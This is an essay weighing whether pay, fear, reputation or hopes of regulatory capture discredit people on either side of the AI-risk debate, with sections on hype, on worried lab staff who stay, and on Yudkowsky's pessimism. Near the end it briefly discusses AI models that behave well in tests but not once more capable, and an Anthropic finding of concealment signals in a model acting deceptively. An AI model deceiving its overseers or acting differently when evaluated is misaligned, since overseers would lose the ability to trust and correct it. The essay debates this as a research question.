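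Safety researchers do have a motive to believe AI is dangerous, since their jobs and standing would suffer if everyone decided it was harmless. But the charge applies equally to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, so one could say he is paid to be an optimist. To support the charge, he would need to show that people become more worried when they start being paid to worry, and calmer when the pay stops. Pay is also a poor explanation for why anyone chooses safety work, because the same skills earn far more at a lab. One of Kulveit's critics wrote that he could probably earn ten times as much working on capabilities, but would rather not die.

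Andreessen also argued that AI is only code with no wish to kill anyone, and that the pessimists offer no testable hypothesis. Those claims are right or wrong whatever he invests in. In 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI agents, similarly complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence, and that no observation could prove it wrong. They want to automate all work, so a ban would ruin their business, but their complaint still deserves an answer. Part of the answer is that Yudkowsky said in 2013 that being able to see what goes on inside an AI would make the problem easier than he expected.

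Critics within AI safety worry more about fear than about money. Kulveit suspects that people who let the threat of doom overrule all their other wishes often end up coercing themselves through fear, like believers who avoid sex because they dread hell. He thinks this is unhealthy and bad for conceptual research, though he believes some people, perhaps a few dozen of those he knows, can weigh the danger sensibly. This is a plausible account of how pessimism could become rigid, but he has only his impressions to support it. Fear also doesn't show that someone's pessimism is unfounded, because a person with good reasons to expect a catastrophe would be frightened too.

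After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the charge became cruder. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of posts accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign to advance left-wing causes or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. He replies that industry insiders and political groups are spreading this story for reasons of their own. He also grants that many well-funded groups do promote warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. If he is right about who is behind the posts, readers have reason to trust them less, but the posts could still be accurate, just as the warnings could be accurate even if rich donors paid for them.

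Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker came closer to the order Lewis recommended. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that AI has real dangers but thinks "doomerism" may be counterproductive. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) thinks Pinker's public writing on AI has been dishonourable, but answers his arguments before attacking his conduct. He also says that Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at simple sums, and that the next model could do them. That is a good reason to discount Pinker's forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but it has much less bearing on whether capable AI will be hard to align.

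### Hype and regulatory capture

Critics also accuse both worried executives and campaigners of talking about danger as advertising or as a bid for regulatory capture. Alexander calls all such stories clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

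Alexander's main evidence about outside experts is the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. That is strong evidence that companies didn't invent the fear. It doesn't show that outsiders are "just as" concerned, because Alexander cites no matching figure for lab staff. The former employees he names aren't a representative sample either, since they spoke up because they were worried.

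Alexander describes Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as unaffiliated with any major AI company, which is a mistake in Hinton's case. In the same passage, Alexander says that Hinton quit Google in 2023. Hinton had worked there for about ten years, so he belongs with Kokotajlo and Coxon as an insider who left. The mistake does little harm to Alexander's case, since someone who resigns to warn the public is unlikely to be advertising for his old employer. But it does mean that only Bengio, of the two, is an independent expert.

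Alexander mentions in brackets that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company, presumably to suggest that the company influences his view. But LeCun was already dismissing such fears at Meta, before he founded the company. If Amodei's early statements count in his favour, LeCun's should too.

The argument that a plot would be foolish is weaker, because companies sometimes do foolish things and it isn't obvious that this one would fail. Anthropic sold its shares to the public two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, and investors bought them eagerly, though they may have done so in spite of the warning. Researchers could now check how the share price moves on days when an executive publishes a warning and there is no other news. If the price typically moves by 4% a day, detecting an average rise of 2% would take about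 31 warnings.

DeepMind's history doesn't fit well with the claim that AI labs talk about extinction for publicity. In the comments on Ngo's essay, someone who joined its communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism and to talk about health and climate instead, and that it took months of internal lobbying to relax this guidance. A lab that saw fear as good publicity would have given the opposite advice, though one person's memory of one company can't settle the matter.

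The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the rules companies ask for, while Alexander's evidence concerns whether people are worried. A founder can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the rules that hurt his company least. Critics also find it odd that companies whose leaders fear for humanity spend very large sums trying to win the market, though those leaders may believe that a careful lab has to stay ahead.

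Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, complained more specifically that Amodei's proposals for a slowdown were relatively weak and that there was no evidence that Anthropic was restraining its own development. This is a good kind of charge because later events can count against it. Anthropic has since delayed a large training run, which weakens the complaint about its conduct but doesn't make the proposals any stronger.

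Capture can also happen when everyone is honest. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* is by a supporter of a pause who became more wary after a long conversation with a critic. The critic expected businesses threatened by AI to exploit a pause and skilled lobbyists to bend the rules towards profit. A badly written law might then permanently damage the chances of alignment. If these predictions are right, they are reasons to oppose certain laws or write them more carefully, but they are not evidence of why anyone asked for the laws.

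### The charge against worried staff who stay

A hypothetical safety researcher thinks AI may well kill everyone and stays at Anthropic because, they say, the world is safer with careful people at the leading lab. A critic says the researcher believes this because of the salary, shares and status.

The motive is real, and Shaya Zarkesh's account of his own thinking at Anthropic shows that it can work in roughly this way. It is much less clear that the belief changes with the motive. Zarkesh's doubts grew after he left, but they had started before that, and rivals' behaviour had changed in the meantime. Marks suggests a useful test for people in his position, which is whether they would be glad if every AI developer had their research. Someone whose real aim was to help their employer win would say no. Marks says yes about his own work, but he has published less of it recently and admits that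 this may be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is too routine to write up, some involves company secrets, and some would make competitors' models more valuable. Outsiders could measure what share of each lab's safety research is published and see whether it falls as the commercial stakes rise.

The charge that worried lab staff justify staying because of their salaries fails mainly because there is another good explanation. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues that worried staff have no duty to quit. His first choice is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. If nobody can arrange one, he wants the safety-minded labs to get as far ahead as possible, stop together just before superintelligence, and use their lead to work on alignment with the help of very advanced AI. They would release a superintelligence only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. He calls this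 plan dangerous but can't think of a better one if there is no pause, and it needs good alignment researchers inside the labs. Alexander doesn't work at a lab, so a person can evidently reach this conclusion without a lab salary.

The conclusion may still be a bad one. Vitalik Buterin, a major donor to the campaign for a ban, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the plan is equivalent to openly racing for American dominance. In both cases, he argues, people decide that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it first. His objection doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's researchers are paid.

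### The charge against a pessimist who won't budge

The matching charge is that Yudkowsky remains convinced of doom because his reputation depends on it. Again the motive is real. He has argued for decades that alignment is extremely hard, and his institute, MIRI, became known for that view. He also co-wrote a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which would make it hard for him to moderate his position publicly.

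To show that this motive controls Yudkowsky's conclusion, a critic would need a case where the evidence changed and his conclusion didn't. The one candidate is his forecast of how fast AI would improve. He used to expect AI to go from fairly weak to superintelligent very quickly, while Christiano expected a much more gradual rise, and Ngo thinks events have vindicated Christiano. A slower rise gives people more time to notice and fix problems, so it should have made Yudkowsky somewhat less pessimistic, but he still wants a worldwide ban.

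But Yudkowsky's argument never depended only on speed. He also thought that good behaviour in tests would not last once an AI became far more capable, and a gradual rise doesn't remove that danger. He said the problem would be easier if people could see inside models. That ability has improved, but researchers disagree about how much. One commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that Anthropic had found signals of concealment inside a model while it was doing something deceptive. Another offered to bet $90 against $10 that in 30 years people will agree that no technique of this era came close to tracking deception reliably. If experts still disagree that strongly, Yudkowsky can reasonably think that his condition has not been met.

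People can also respond correctly to evidence and still be accused of ignoring it, because their change of mind is too small for outsiders to notice. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 95% chance, or odds of 19 to 1, and then learns something that halves the odds. Their estimate falls only to about 90%, and they will probably keep asking for the same policy. An optimist at 5% who learns something that doubles the odds rises only to about 10%.
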